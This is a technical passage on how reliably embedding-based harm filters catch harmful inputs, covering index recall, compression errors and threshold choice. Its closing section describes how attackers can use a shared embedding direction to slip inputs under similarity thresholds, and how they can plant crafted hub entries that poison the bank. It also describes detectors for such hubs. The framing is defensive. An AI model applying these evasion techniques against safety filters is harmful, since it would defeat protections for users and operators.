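Operators usually choose an index's settings so that search recall, averaged over a set of test queries, reaches a target such as 0.9 or 0.99. The same average can describe an index that misses one neighbour in ten on every query, or one that finds everything for nine queries in ten and nothing for the tenth. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues defined Robustness-δ@K, the share of queries for which the search finds at least a fraction δ of the K nearest entries. For m queries, that is

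$$\text{Robustness-}\delta@K=\frac{\text{number of queries with search recall}\ \ge\ \delta}{m}$$

With K = 10 and δ = 0.1, the metric is the share of queries for which the search finds at least one of the ten nearest entries.

On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real search questions, the indexes DiskANN and ScaNN were both set to an average recall of 0.9. DiskANN found none of the ten nearest passages for 4.8% of questions, compared with 0.9% for ScaNN (Robustness-0.1@10 of 0.952 and 0.991), although DiskANN found all ten for 76.6%. The gap between the two indexes varied with the data.

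| Test set, average recall 0.9 | DiskANN found none of the top ten | ScaNN found none of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and text passages (MS MARCO) | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Text queries for images | 2.1% | 0.03% |
| Image queries for images (DEEP) | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The averages hide more in some collections than in others. On DEEP, which has few hard queries, even DiskANN rarely came back with nothing.

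Removing the worst failures from a graph search takes a lot of extra computation. On the text-to-image data, HNSW with a list of 4,096 entries and up to 128 links per entry found at least three of the ten nearest for 99.88% of queries, but handled only 451 queries a second. IVF reached 99.75% at 3,395 queries a second. Searching only 8 of its 10,000 partitions was enough for IVF to find at least one of the ten nearest for 98% of queries.

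This makes partition indexes attractive for a filter when the bank has many close examples of a harm and finding any one of them is enough. It is much less informative about a rare case, where the search has to find one particular entry.

### One match or ten

Suppose an approximate search finds each matching entry in the bank with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If a common type of harmful input has ten matches, the search misses all of them with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in ten billion. If rare harmful inputs have only one match each, the search misses that match for 10% of them.

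The one-in-ten-billion figure for common harms is too optimistic because real misses are correlated. A graph search that stops in the wrong region misses all ten matches together. At the same average recall, DiskANN missed every neighbour for 4.8% of queries on MS MARCO. Those queries account for nearly half of all the neighbours it missed, since it missed 10% of neighbours overall.

A rough model can allow for this. Say that a search goes completely wrong with probability h, and otherwise finds each match independently with probability a. An input with r matches then loses all of them with probability

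$$h+(1-h)(1-a)^r$$

Setting h to each index's share of empty-handed searches on MS MARCO, and choosing a so that the average recall is 0.9, gives these results:

| Matches in the bank | Independent misses | Model based on DiskANN | Model based on ScaNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 4.8% | 0.9% |

At the same average recall, the loss for a lone match is the same in every column, but extra examples help by different amounts. With the DiskANN figures, a second example halves the loss and the next eight do almost nothing. With the ScaNN figures, a second example removes most of the loss. Adding a few variants of a rare attack to the bank therefore helps the search as well as coverage, but it can't make up for an index that regularly searches the wrong region.

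These figures come from tests of databases, so applying them to harm filters is an inference. The model assumes that a lone match is as easy to find as the average neighbour. It could be easier to find if it is much closer to the input than anything else in the bank, or harder if few links lead to it.

Loh and Lee's experiment on image copy detection is a closer parallel, because the task was to find every stored image within a fixed distance of a query, much as a filter looks for entries above a threshold. The bank held 10 million images, including 6,956 copies of 826 of the query images, or about eight copies each. HNSW, with a list of 4,096 entries, found 97% of the copies. It missed at least one copy for 138 queries, and it missed every copy for 68 of those, or 8.2% of the 826. A filter under the maximum rule needs only one copy, so it would still have flagged the other 70.

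HNSW missed 185 copies in total, and at least 70 of these belonged to the 70 queries that lost only some of their copies. The 68 queries that lost every copy therefore lost at most 115 between them, an average of less than two each, and at least 21 of these queries had only one copy. So the queries with few copies were the ones at risk of losing them all, as the lone-match calculation predicts. This dataset is hard for any index because the nearest images are barely closer to the query than the next hundred, so searches of other banks may miss fewer copies. But IVF, tuned to an average recall of 0.99, also missed at least one copy for 5.7% of the queries.

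Range retrieval means finding every item within a fixed distance of a query. *Range Retrieval with Graph-Based Indices* (2025) notes that researchers have studied it much less than searching for a fixed number of neighbours. A range query may have no results or thousands. The paper's methods stop early when there seems to be nothing to find and search longer when there is a lot, which made them 5 to 10 times faster on average than a simple baseline. Most inputs to a harm filter have no match, so stopping early would save a lot of computation. But an input with one match may look just like an input with none until the search reaches that match, so the search could stop too soon and miss it. Anyone who uses early stopping in a filter should test it on inputs with exactly one match.

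In a filter that takes a vote, a missed neighbour matters only if it changes the majority. Loh and Lee measured something similar by finding the most frequent tag among the images that each search returned. With average recall at 0.99, this tag differed from the one found by exact search for 0.5% to 1.9% of queries, depending on the index and the number of neighbours. With average recall at 0.9, it differed for 2.9% to 17.2%. Close votes are the easiest to change, and among ten neighbours the leading tag was ahead by only about one on average. A filter can therefore miss a rare harm that has only a narrow majority, and it can also raise a false alarm if the search misses a harmless neighbour.

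### Unfamiliar inputs and changing banks

Loh and Lee found that indexes with an average recall of 0.99 still fell below 0.99 on many individual queries. They tuned three kinds of index to that average on collections of about a million vectors. When they asked for the 100 nearest entries (k = 100) and the queries resembled the stored data, 5.0% to 19.2% of queries had recall below 0.99.

The figure of up to 19% mainly shows how unevenly an index can perform. It isn't the share of harmful inputs that a filter would miss. At k = 100, a query falls below 0.99 recall if the search misses two of its 100 neighbours. If those are the 60th and 90th closest, the maximum rule gives the same score and the filter still flags the input.

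Queries unlike the stored data did far worse. Loh and Lee searched a bank of images with text queries and a bank of encyclopedia paragraphs with real user questions. They had tuned the indexes on the stored vectors, as an operator without a log of past queries would have to do. Between 51.4% and 99.6% of these queries had recall below 0.99 at k = 100. On one image collection, IVF found on average only 37% of the ten nearest entries.

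A harm filter can easily have the same mismatch. Its bank may hold short attack fragments in English while its users write long messages in many languages, and a rare case is by definition unlike most of the bank. It is an open question whether this mismatch is as damaging as the one between text and images.

Tuning on 1,000 past queries of the same kind greatly reduced the share below 0.99, to between 4.5% and 18.7% for the indexes that could reach the target average at all. However, a log of ordinary traffic contains few harmful inputs. At a base rate of 0.2%, a sample of 1,000 would include about two, and probably none of a rare kind. Tuning on such a log therefore fits the index to harmless messages, for which the filter has nothing to find. Known harmful inputs that aren't in the bank would make better test queries.

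The bank also changes, and quick updates are the main selling point of these filters. Loh and Lee tuned four indexes to an average recall of 0.99 on a text-to-image collection, then updated them five times without retuning. Each update added a batch of new entries and deleted the oldest.

| Index | Queries below 0.99 before the updates | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| IVF | 13.5% | 22.3% |
| FreshDiskANN, a version of DiskANN for changing data | 13.8% | 20.0% |
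| HNSW | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Quake, which adjusts itself to a recall target | 7.9% | 17.5% |

In a partition index, new entries join partitions whose centres are based on the old data, so the new entries tend to lie farther from those centres. Updates don't always make results worse; the share of poor results fell when new entries arrived one cluster at a time and nothing was deleted. But an operator who adds examples of a new attack needs the search to find those examples in particular, and can't tell from last month's average whether it does.

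### A guarantee for every input

Loh and Lee propose an index whose guarantee applies to each query separately. The operator picks a target recall τ and a failure probability p, and for every query q the index satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{search recall}(q)<\tau]\le p$$

The operator randomly rotates the vectors when building the index, and the probability is over that random choice. It doesn't depend on which queries people send, so it applies to unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones.

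The method divides the bank into partitions, as IVF does, but checks entries in all of them. It first computes exact distances to the entries in the two nearest partitions and takes the k-th smallest as a radius. The true k nearest neighbours must all lie within that radius, since the search has already found k entries that do. For every other entry, it uses a short code with one bit per coordinate to estimate the distance, and discards the entry if the estimate exceeds the radius by more than an error allowance. It then computes exact distances for the remaining entries, typically about 0.17% of the bank.

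The method can lose a true neighbour only if the estimate for that neighbour is wrong by more than the allowance. This is where the rotation comes in. The error of a short code depends on how a vector happens to lie relative to the coordinate axes, and some data might lie badly. After a random rotation, the error follows a known distribution whatever the data, so the index can set the allowance to keep the chance of losing any given neighbour below a chosen value β. The expected number of lost neighbours is then at most kβ, and by Markov's inequality

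$$\Pr[\text{at least } m+1 \text{ neighbours lost}]\le\frac{k\beta}{m+1}$$

where m is the number of misses that the target recall permits. A filter under the maximum rule needs only the single nearest entry, so k = 1, m = 0 and the bound is simply β. With β at 1%, a harmful input that the bank covers has at most a 1% chance of slipping past the search, whether it has one match or ten.

In tests, failure rates stayed well below the limit. With p set to 1%, Loh and Lee ran all 1,000 test queries from each of the two hardest collections under 1,000 different rotations. About 0.04% of the searches failed, and no query failed under more than five rotations. In the copy detection experiment, the method missed no copies.

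The guaranteed search took 2.5 times as long per query as HNSW tuned to an average recall of 0.99 (geometric mean over the 15 settings in which HNSW reached that recall). When the server processed queries in batches, HNSW handled 1.3 times as many as the guaranteed search. The difference varied a lot between collections, as these times for finding the ten nearest entries show.

| Collection | Guaranteed search | HNSW | HNSW queries below 0.99 |
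|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 1 million (GIST) | 1.75 ms | 2.90 ms | 8.3% |
| Text queries for images, 1 million (laion) | 3.57 ms | 9.60 ms | 9.8% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers, 1.34 million | 1.49 ms | 0.15 ms | 18.2% |
| Text passages, 8.84 million (MS MARCO) | 8.86 ms | 0.22 ms | 9.9% |

With the guaranteed search, at most 0.1% of queries fell below 0.99 recall in all of these. HNSW was much faster on the two text collections, where the queries resembled the stored data. On two collections of 100 million vectors, also with ordinary queries, Loh and Lee tuned HNSW to a stricter standard, under which at most 1% of the tuning queries could fall below the target recall. HNSW was still 4.8 times faster per query than the guaranteed search at a target of 0.99, and 19 times faster at 0.9. On queries unlike the stored data, the guaranteed search was 2.9 times faster than the fastest alternative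 that reached 0.99.

A search that takes 9 milliseconds instead of 0.2 is unlikely to matter to the user of a chatbot whose filter has a few million entries, but a platform that screens every upload might find it hard to justify the extra servers that slower search requires.

The guarantee holds only if queries and updates don't depend on the rotation, so the operator has to keep the random seed secret. Repeated attempts also aren't independent. When Loh and Lee loosened the settings to produce more failures, a query that failed once failed again at the next step 87% to 88% of the time if the index changed only by small updates. Drawing a new rotation reduced this to the rate expected from hard queries alone. A harmful message that gets past the search may therefore keep getting past it until the operator redraws the rotation.

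The bound is weaker for filters that use search results to decide what enters the bank, for example by storing an upload only if it has no match yet. If j earlier results have influenced the bank since the last redraw, the bound rises from p to (1 + j)p. To stay at 1% after 999 such decisions, the operator would have to set p to 0.001%. Lowering p slows queries relatively little. Reducing it from 1% to 0.01% made single queries 1.37 times slower on average, and reducing it to one in a hundred million made them 2.25 times slower.

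### Searching the rare examples exactly

An operator with a very large bank could also keep the rare examples in a separate small bank and search that one exactly. With 50,000 vectors of 768 numbers, this would add about 154 MB and 3 or 4 milliseconds per input on one thread. The large index would still handle the common harms, where an input usually has several matches. Loh and Lee found a similar split useful for searches restricted to part of a bank. When less than 1% of the entries qualified, searching those entries exactly was faster than using their own index.

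The operator can find the rare examples by running one exact search per entry offline and listing the entries that have no other entry above the threshold. This takes a lot of computation for a bank of hundreds of millions, but each new entry needs only one search. An entry with no close neighbours may be a mistake to delete, or it may be the only entry that can catch a particular kind of harm.

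## What does compressing the embeddings cost?

An index reduces the number of comparisons but doesn't make the vectors smaller, so an operator with a very large bank of examples will usually store a compressed version of each vector. This makes the similarity scores slightly wrong. An error changes the filter's decision only if it moves the score across the threshold, so the filter almost always still catches close copies of a stored example. It is more likely to miss inputs that should score just above the threshold, which often include unusual variants of a known harm.

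### Three ways to shorten a vector

The simplest method is to drop dimensions, for example by keeping the first 256 of 768 numbers and rescaling the result to length 1. This works best with models that had Matryoshka training, which packs the most useful information into the first numbers. For other models, the operator can use principal component analysis (PCA), which rotates the vectors so that the first coordinates capture as much of the variation as possible, and keeps only those. Storing each number in one byte instead of four saves additional space, and *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) notes that the two savings multiply. Keeping a third of the dimensions and using a quarter of the bytes for each takes a twelfth of the original space.

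Product quantisation cuts each vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest one from a short list of typical pieces. For example, a vector might have 96 pieces of 8 numbers each, with 256 typical pieces for each position, found by clustering. The filter can then store each piece as a one-byte reference to the list. To score an input, it computes how well the input's pieces match the typical ones, then looks up and adds 96 of those values to get the approximate similarity to any entry. The typical pieces reflect the bank as a whole, so they probably fit unusual examples less well than common ones.

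The third method keeps one bit per number, 1 if the number is positive and 0 if it is negative. A variant draws random hyperplanes, which are flat boundaries through the origin, and uses one bit to record which side of each the vector lies on, so the operator can choose the code length by choosing the number of hyperplanes. The filter compares two codes by counting the bits that differ, as it would with perceptual hashes.

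| Stored form | Bytes per vector | 300 million vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 768 numbers, 4 bytes each | 3,072 | 922 GB |
| First 256 numbers, 4 bytes each | 1,024 | 307 GB |
| First 256 numbers, 1 byte each | 256 | 77 GB |
| Product quantisation, 96 pieces | 96 | 29 GB |
| One bit per number | 96 | 29 GB |
| 256 random hyperplanes | 32 | 9.6 GB |

### How a 1-bit code blurs the threshold

For random hyperplanes, the size of the error is easy to calculate. If two vectors have cosine similarity s and the angle between them is θ, a random hyperplane separates them with probability

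$$P(\text{bit differs})=\frac{\theta}{\pi}=\frac{\arccos s}{\pi}$$

This is because the hyperplane cuts the plane containing both vectors along a line in a random direction. That line can point anywhere within a half-turn of π radians, and it passes between the vectors for θ of those radians, where θ is the angle between the vectors.

At a similarity of 0.80, the angle is 36.9 degrees and 20.5% of the bits should differ, or about 52 of 256. A filter with a threshold of 0.80 would therefore flag an input if its code differs from a stored one in 52 bits or fewer. An input with a true similarity of 0.85 is expected to differ in 45 bits, but the actual number varies with the hyperplanes, with a standard deviation of

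$$\sqrt{256\times 0.177\times 0.823}\approx 6.1$$

It comes out at 53 or more about 12% of the time, and the filter then misses the input.

| True similarity | Expected number of differing bits | Chance that the filter flags the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 26 | over 99.999% |
| 0.90 | 37 | 99.6% |
| 0.85 | 45 | 88% |
| 0.82 | 50 | 68% |
| 0.80 | 52 | 51% |
| 0.75 | 59 | 17% |

A light rewording of a stored attack might score 0.95, and compression makes practically no difference to it. A rare input whose only match scores 0.85 has a 0.88 chance of still being matched after compression, which is the chance assumed earlier in the invented figures for rare cases. The operator draws the hyperplanes only once, so sending the same message again gives the same result.

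The bottom row of the table shows the opposite error. With exact scores, no input at 0.75 would reach the threshold, but with the code, 17% of them do. Most of these inputs may well be harmless, so the operator gets more false alarms and has a reason to lower the limit on differing bits. Lowering it would make the filter miss even more of the borderline harmful inputs.

Longer codes reduce both errors. With 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes, the filter would miss about 1% of inputs at 0.85.

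### What re-ranking can and can't repair

Many systems use the compressed vectors only for a first pass, then fetch the original vectors from disk to re-rank the candidates. This corrects the candidates' scores and removes false matches, but, as with an approximate index, it can't recover an entry that the first pass missed.

So the first pass needs a looser cutoff than the final threshold. If it keeps every entry within 60 differing bits instead of 52, it loses fewer than 1% of matches at 0.85 similarity. It also lets through more than half of the entries at 0.75, but re-ranking removes those. The looser cutoff requires more reading from disk, and the amount depends on how many entries lie just below the threshold.

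A first pass that keeps a fixed number of candidates is riskier, because less similar entries can displace the real match. Suppose the only entry that would flag a rare input has a similarity of 0.85 to it, 1,000 other entries have a similarity of 0.75, and the first pass keeps the best 100. If the errors are independent, the codes of about 106 of the other entries will differ from the input's code in 50 bits or fewer, which is enough to fill the list. The real match then drops out if its code differs in 51 bits or more, which happens about 19% of the time.

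Published results for re-ranking look much better than this. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) compared 33 embedding models on 551 search tasks. Keeping one bit per number lowered ranking quality by 6.50 points on a 100-point scale, and re-ranking the top 100 with the original vectors cut the loss to 0.93. But each task had only about 1,000 to 10,000 documents, so the top 100 was between 1% and 10% of the collection. The same share of a million-entry bank would be 10,000 to 100,000 candidates. The result is good evidence that re-ranking corrects the scoring errors from compression, but much weaker evidence that 100 candidates are enough for a large bank.

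Loh and Lee make 1-bit codes more accurate by encoding the difference between a vector and the centre of its partition in their index. The error of the estimated distance is proportional to the length of that difference, so the estimate is less accurate for an unusual example far from every centre. A fixed error allowance would therefore be less safe for such an example.

### Averages and individual inputs

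Most tests of compression report an average over many queries, and the average loss is often small. In *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026), five models kept 94% to 98% of their ranking quality when cut to 512 dimensions and at least 88% at 256. Quality dropped sharply only at 64 dimensions, to between 62.5% and 80.4%.

The effect of compression also depends on the task. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) combined fewer dimensions with fewer bits and found that several models kept at least 99% of their classification performance with less than 0.1% of the original storage. Search performance generally fell the most, probably because sorting texts into a few broad classes needs much less detail than finding one particular text. A similarity filter that depends on a single stored example is closer to search than to classification.

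Even in search, average ranking quality can stay stable while many individual results change. *Where Post-Training Quantization Breaks Text Embedders* (2026) and *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval* both looked at this by compressing the embedding model itself rather than the stored vectors. Compressing the model also shifts the embeddings slightly. With 4-bit weights, the first paper measured almost no change in average ranking quality, but 13% to 22% of the top ten results were different, and for roughly half of all queries the original tenth result had left the top ten.

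*The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) explains why one such average stayed flat. In a test that searched for images by caption, almost as many queries gained the correct image as lost it. The top result changed a quarter as often for queries whose correct image stood out clearly from the alternatives as it did for other queries.

The same could happen in a filter. If harmful inputs lie about equally on both sides of the threshold, compression moves some above it and others below it, and the measured recall barely changes. An operator who compares only overall recall before and after compression would not notice that the filter had stopped catching a particular kind of attack.

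*Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation* (Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on which items compression harms most. The study shortened embeddings with PCA and measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours remained in its top ten. For 872 sentences and a model with 384 dimensions, an average of 63% remained at 128 dimensions and 38% at 32. With all three sentence models combined, the share rose steadily from the quarter of sentences in the sparsest regions to the quarter in the densest.

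On the SciFact search dataset (300 queries and 5,183 documents), cutting the vectors to 32 dimensions lowered recall in the top ten by 18.6 percentage points on average, and queries in sparse regions lost more. On a second dataset, NFCorpus, the researchers found no such difference between sparse and crowded regions at 32 dimensions. This may be because NFCorpus queries varied little in how crowded their surroundings were, but a direct test of that explanation was inconclusive.

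Sparseness also turned out to be mostly a proxy for how much of an item's vector lies in the directions that PCA keeps and how clearly its nearest neighbours stand out from the next ones. Once Loganathan and colleagues accounted for these and a few other properties, sparseness explained at most another 1% of the variation. A rare example may therefore still be matched correctly after compression if its match is far closer than anything else. It is more likely to be missed if what makes it distinctive lies in the discarded directions, which is plausible when PCA has been fitted mostly to common content.

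Giving the fragile items longer vectors failed in the one search test that tried it. Using 128 dimensions for queries in sparse regions and 32 for the rest gave worse rankings than using 80 for all of them. Keeping a small bank of rare examples uncompressed differs from this approach because it takes no dimensions away from anything else.

### A bigger bank needs a stricter threshold

Compression makes large banks affordable, but a large bank has a cost of its own. If a harmless input falsely matches any one entry with average probability p, then with N entries it has Np false matches on average. The chance of at least one is no higher than that:

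$$P(\text{harmless input flagged})\le Np$$

When false matches are rare and don't cluster, the chance is close to Np. To flag at most 0.1% of harmless inputs with a million entries, the operator needs

$$p\approx\frac{0.001}{1{,}000{,}000}=10^{-9}$$

or one false match in a billion comparisons. With a thousand entries, one in a million would do.

How much this raises the threshold depends on the embedding model. Suppose similarities between harmless inputs and stored entries follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. These figures are invented, and real data tend to have more near matches than a bell curve predicts.

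| Entries in the bank | Allowed false match rate per comparison | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.68 |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 0.80 |
| 1 billion | 1 in a trillion | 0.90 |

The smallest bank would catch a harmful input whose best match scores 0.75, and the other two would miss it, even if all three hold the same matching example. Adding entries never lowers recall at a fixed threshold, but here the threshold rises as the bank grows. Each added variant of a common harm contributes false alarms, so the threshold has to rise to keep the total within the false-alarm limit, and the stricter threshold applies to the rare examples too.

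This is another reason to keep rare examples in a separate bank. Suppose 50,000 of the million entries are rare examples, and the operator gives each bank half of the 0.1% budget. In the same invented model, the rare bank's threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.76, while the main bank's rises only to 0.81. The gain would be smaller if harmless inputs resembled the rare examples more than the common ones.

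Caspari, Dinzinger and colleagues (2025) measured how the effect of compression on text search changes with collection size in *CoRECT*. They took 65 questions with ten relevant passages each and added irrelevant passages to grow the collection from 10,000 to 100 million. The table shows the average share of the relevant passages that appeared in the top 100 results, with uncompressed vectors and with vectors compressed to one bit per number.

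| Model | 10,000 passages, full | 10,000 passages, 1-bit | 100 million passages, full | 100 million passages, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jina V3 | 83.9% | 83.4% | 44.2% | 41.4% |
| Snowflake V1 | 80.3% | 78.9% | 50.9% | 32.5% |
| Multilingual E5 | 84.3% | 71.2% | 50.9% | 19.2% |

1-bit codes lowered Snowflake V1's result by just over 1 point in the small collection and by 18 in the large one, so a trial on a small bank would not have revealed the problem. Setting each bit by whether the coordinate was above its median, instead of above zero, doubled E5's result on 100 million passages to 39.5% but lowered Snowflake V1's to 18.0%.

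Dropping dimensions followed a similar pattern. Snowflake V2, which had Matryoshka training, did nearly as well with 256 of its 768 dimensions as with all of them, but at 96 its recall dropped sharply even with 100,000 passages. The two models without such training already did measurably worse with half their dimensions at a million passages.

The quality of the top ten results was much more stable than recall in the top 100. This is encouraging for inputs with a very close match, and it agrees with the calculation for 1-bit codes. But these tests don't use a threshold, so they don't measure how many matches a filter would lose with false alarms held constant.

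### Detection at one false match in ten million

The October 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues compares two ways of recognising media that have lost their origin data, while holding false matches constant. A watermark is an invisible mark that the publisher adds before release, and a fingerprint is a perceptual hash or embedding that a service computes from the content and looks up in a registry. Fingerprints are more like a harm filter, since people who spread harmful images have little reason to watermark them.

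The image test used a registry of 98,985 product photographs. The researchers altered 2,000 of these in 35 ways, including compression, cropping, rotation and added text, and used exact search to look up each altered copy. They also altered pictures that had never been in the registry in the same ways, then used half of them to set each method's threshold and the other half to test it. They counted a copy as detected only if the right original came first and its score passed the threshold.

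With one false match allowed per ten million comparisons (10⁻⁷), the results were as follows.

| Method | Bytes per image | Altered copies detected |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest | 1,024 | 75.5% |
| SSCD, an embedding trained to recognise copies | 2,048 | 71.2% |
| DINOv2-B, a general-purpose embedding | 3,072 | 65.0% |
| DINOv2-S, a smaller version | 1,536 | 61.2% |
| PDQ, also trying flips and quarter turns | 32 | 54.6% |
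| DINOv2-S as a 256-bit hyperplane code | 32 | 51.9% |
| PDQ | 32 | 49.5% |
| ISCC, a standardised image hash | 8 | 42.7% |
| pHash, an older image hash | 8 | 37.3% |
| OpenCLIP, a general-purpose embedding | 2,048 | 35.6% |

At one false match per hundred million comparisons (10⁻⁸), SSCD still detected 69.7% and DINOv2-S 57.1%. The 64-bit versions of ISCC and pHash detected nothing, because even the strictest rule, accepting only identical hashes, produced too many false matches. The calibration data contained about 2.7 billion comparisons, so the target allowed about 27 false matches, but more pairs of different pictures than that had the same 64-bit hash.

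Many product photographs show an object of similar shape on a white background, so their 64-bit codes coincide more often than random codes, which would almost never match in so few comparisons. pHash was already close to its limit at 10⁻⁷, where the 95% interval for its detection rate ran from 0% to 38%. Embeddings avoid this limit because their similarities can take many more values.

The million-entry example above would require a false-match rate of 10⁻⁹, which the benchmark can't test. At that rate, its calibration data would contain only two or three false matches, and the researchers wanted at least five before reporting a result.

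The averages in the table also combine very different kinds of alteration. All the methods worked well on compressed and resized pictures. When pictures were cropped to 70% of their width and height, PDQ never ranked the right original first, while DINOv2-S did so for 91% of the copies and SSCD for 98%. None of the methods did well on pictures pasted into a screenshot, and the best ranked the original first in 18% of cases. In a harm filter, copies like these would be rare cases even though the original is in the bank.

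*MONET* describes the same weakness in a much larger collection. Cropped or flipped copies could be as far apart in pHash distance as unrelated pictures, so no threshold was reliable. SSCD embeddings with a threshold of 0.75 found another 5.2 million near-duplicates to remove from a pool of more than 110 million images. In manual checks, pairs above the threshold were consistently near-duplicates.

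On the benchmark, DINOv2-S ranked the right original first for 87.7% of the altered copies but, with a strict threshold, detected only 61.2%. For more than a quarter of the copies, the search found the right original but the score was too low to accept.

Compression made detection worse. The 256-bit code of the same embedding ranked the original first in 83.2% of cases, only 4.5 points below the uncompressed embedding, but its detection rate at the strict threshold was 9.3 points lower. As in the hyperplane calculation, compression mostly affected scores near the threshold rather than the ranking.

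The researchers got all these detection rates by removing pairs of near-copies in the catalogue, such as the same artwork on two phone cases, before setting the thresholds. When they left these pairs in and counted them as false matches, the thresholds had to rise so far that no method detected more than 24% of the altered copies, whichever of the two ways they set the thresholds. A harm filter can face the same problem if its users post harmless versions of a meme whose hateful version is in the bank.

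A second check didn't solve this. The researchers accepted a match only if enough details of the altered picture lined up with those of the best candidate. With false matches held to the same level, DINOv2-S detected 60.9% with the check and 61.2% without it. Many of the remaining false matches were near-copies, whose details also line up. Re-ranking with uncompressed vectors has the same limit. It can correct errors added by compression, but not a high score that the embedding model itself gives to a harmless near-copy.

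## How can adversaries exploit the geometry of embeddings?

The misses described so far are accidental, but some people will keep changing a harmful input until a filter lets it through, and others may try to get false examples into the bank. Embeddings fill the space unevenly, which can help both groups.

### A direction that all texts share

If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, the average of many unrelated ones would be close to zero. Ren, Sun and Liang averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of 38 models in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025). The length of the average ranged from 0.19 to 0.86, where a single embedding has length 1, and for 16 models it was at least 0.80. The sample probably overstates how common long averages are, because the researchers favoured models that had them after seeing early results. In the multilingual model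 they checked, the direction of the average barely depended on language, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 between the average over English sentences and the average over ten languages.

So every text's embedding has a component along a shared direction, whatever the text is about. If that component is a, two texts have similarity

$$\cos(x,b)=a^2+(1-a^2)\,r$$

where r is the similarity of what remains once the shared part is gone. With a = 0.8, two unrelated texts (r = 0) already score 0.64. A threshold of 0.85 looks strict, but it corresponds to r = 0.58.

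The table shows the formula's results for five of the models, with *a* set to the length of the average. The last column gives the change in average benchmark score, in percentage points, after Ren and colleagues removed the shared direction.

| Model | a | Score of unrelated texts | r at a threshold of 0.85 | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5 large | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.46 | +0.62 |
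| Snowflake Arctic M | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.64 | +0.69 |
| BGE base | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.77 | +0.23 |
| Nomic v1 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.77 | +0.08 |
| MiniLM L6 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.84 | −0.05 |

An operator who switches models but keeps the old threshold may therefore get a very different filter. The shared direction also narrows the useful range of scores, so with a = 0.8, a compression error of 0.02 in the score corresponds to an error of almost 0.06 in r.

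If a were the same for every text, an operator could allow for all this by choosing the threshold on real data. But it varies. When the input has component a and the stored example has component c, the similarity is

$$ac+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-c^2)}\;r$$

Suppose r is 0.60 and the stored example has a shared component of c = 0.8. With r unchanged, an input with a shared component of a = 0.8 scores 0.86, while one with a = 0.7 scores 0.82. An input with an unusually small shared component tends to score lower against the whole bank of stored examples, so the weakness affects more than one kind of harm. In January 2025, Haoyu Liang and colleagues reported that attackers could use the shared direction to weaken embedding-based safeguards.

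The remedy is to subtract the shared part and rescale the rest to length 1:

$$x'=\frac{x-(x\cdot u)\,u}{\|x-(x\cdot u)\,u\|}$$

Here u is the shared direction, and r is the similarity of two corrected vectors. The operator can correct the stored vectors without running the embedding model again, but has to choose a new threshold because every score changes. The shared direction should come from texts embedded the same way as the filter's inputs. In one model that accepts instructions, adding a classification instruction rotated the average vector by about 30 degrees.

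Removing one direction clearly improved classification for 29 of the 38 models and clearly harmed it for none, though the gains were small. Whitening, a more drastic correction that evens out the spread in every direction, lowered the average score of all five models in the table, by up to 5.2 points. These results are good evidence that removing one direction takes little compute and is fairly safe. But Ren and colleagues ran ordinary classification and search tasks without adversaries, so the results don't show how much removal protects a filter.

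### Entries that are close to everything

A hub is an entry that is among the nearest neighbours of a great many inputs. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) explains that points near the centre of the data appear closer to all the others, while some points hardly ever come up in a search. For example, if texts have an average component of 0.8 along the shared direction, a stored example with the same component scores 0.64 on average against random texts, while one with a component of 0.95 scores 0.76.

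Under the maximum rule, a hub in a bank of harmful examples causes false alarms on many kinds of harmless inputs. It can't directly hide a harmful input, but the operator may respond by raising the threshold for the whole bank, which lets through rare harmful cases that only just reached the old threshold. In a filter that takes a vote among the k nearest examples, a hub labelled harmless occupies one of the k places for many inputs, including harmful ones. Hubs can also displace a rare match when a first pass keeps a fixed number of candidates.

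Hubs arise naturally, but attackers can also create them. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a single crafted item became the top result for over 21,000 of 25,000 test queries. The paper reports that ordinary documents appear in the top results for about 2% to 5% of queries, while crafted hubs appear for 20% to 50% or more.

This makes hubs fairly easy to spot. Habler and colleagues built a scanner that runs a sample of queries, counts how often each entry comes up, and looks for entries with counts far above the median. It also checks whether an entry's hits come from many unrelated topics. In their tests, it found 90% of planted hubs when limited to flagging 0.2% of all entries, and 100% when the limit was 0.4%.

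A periodic scan leaves time for a hub to do damage before the next one. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, therefore test each entry before it joins the collection. They keep M test queries and record the similarity τ_j between each query q_j and its tenth-nearest entry. A new entry d gets the score

$$h(d)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\cos(d,q_j)>\tau_j\right]$$

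which is the share of test queries whose top ten it would enter. Entries that score too high go to a person for review. With 100,000 documents and 5,571 test queries, the check took about a millisecond per document.

At the chosen setting, the check caught every crafted vector in the main test. Hubs made of real text were harder to catch, with recall averaging 91% over five runs and falling to 79% in the worst. The check held back about 1% of ordinary documents but 86% of natural hubs, because natural hubs resemble crafted ones by its measure.

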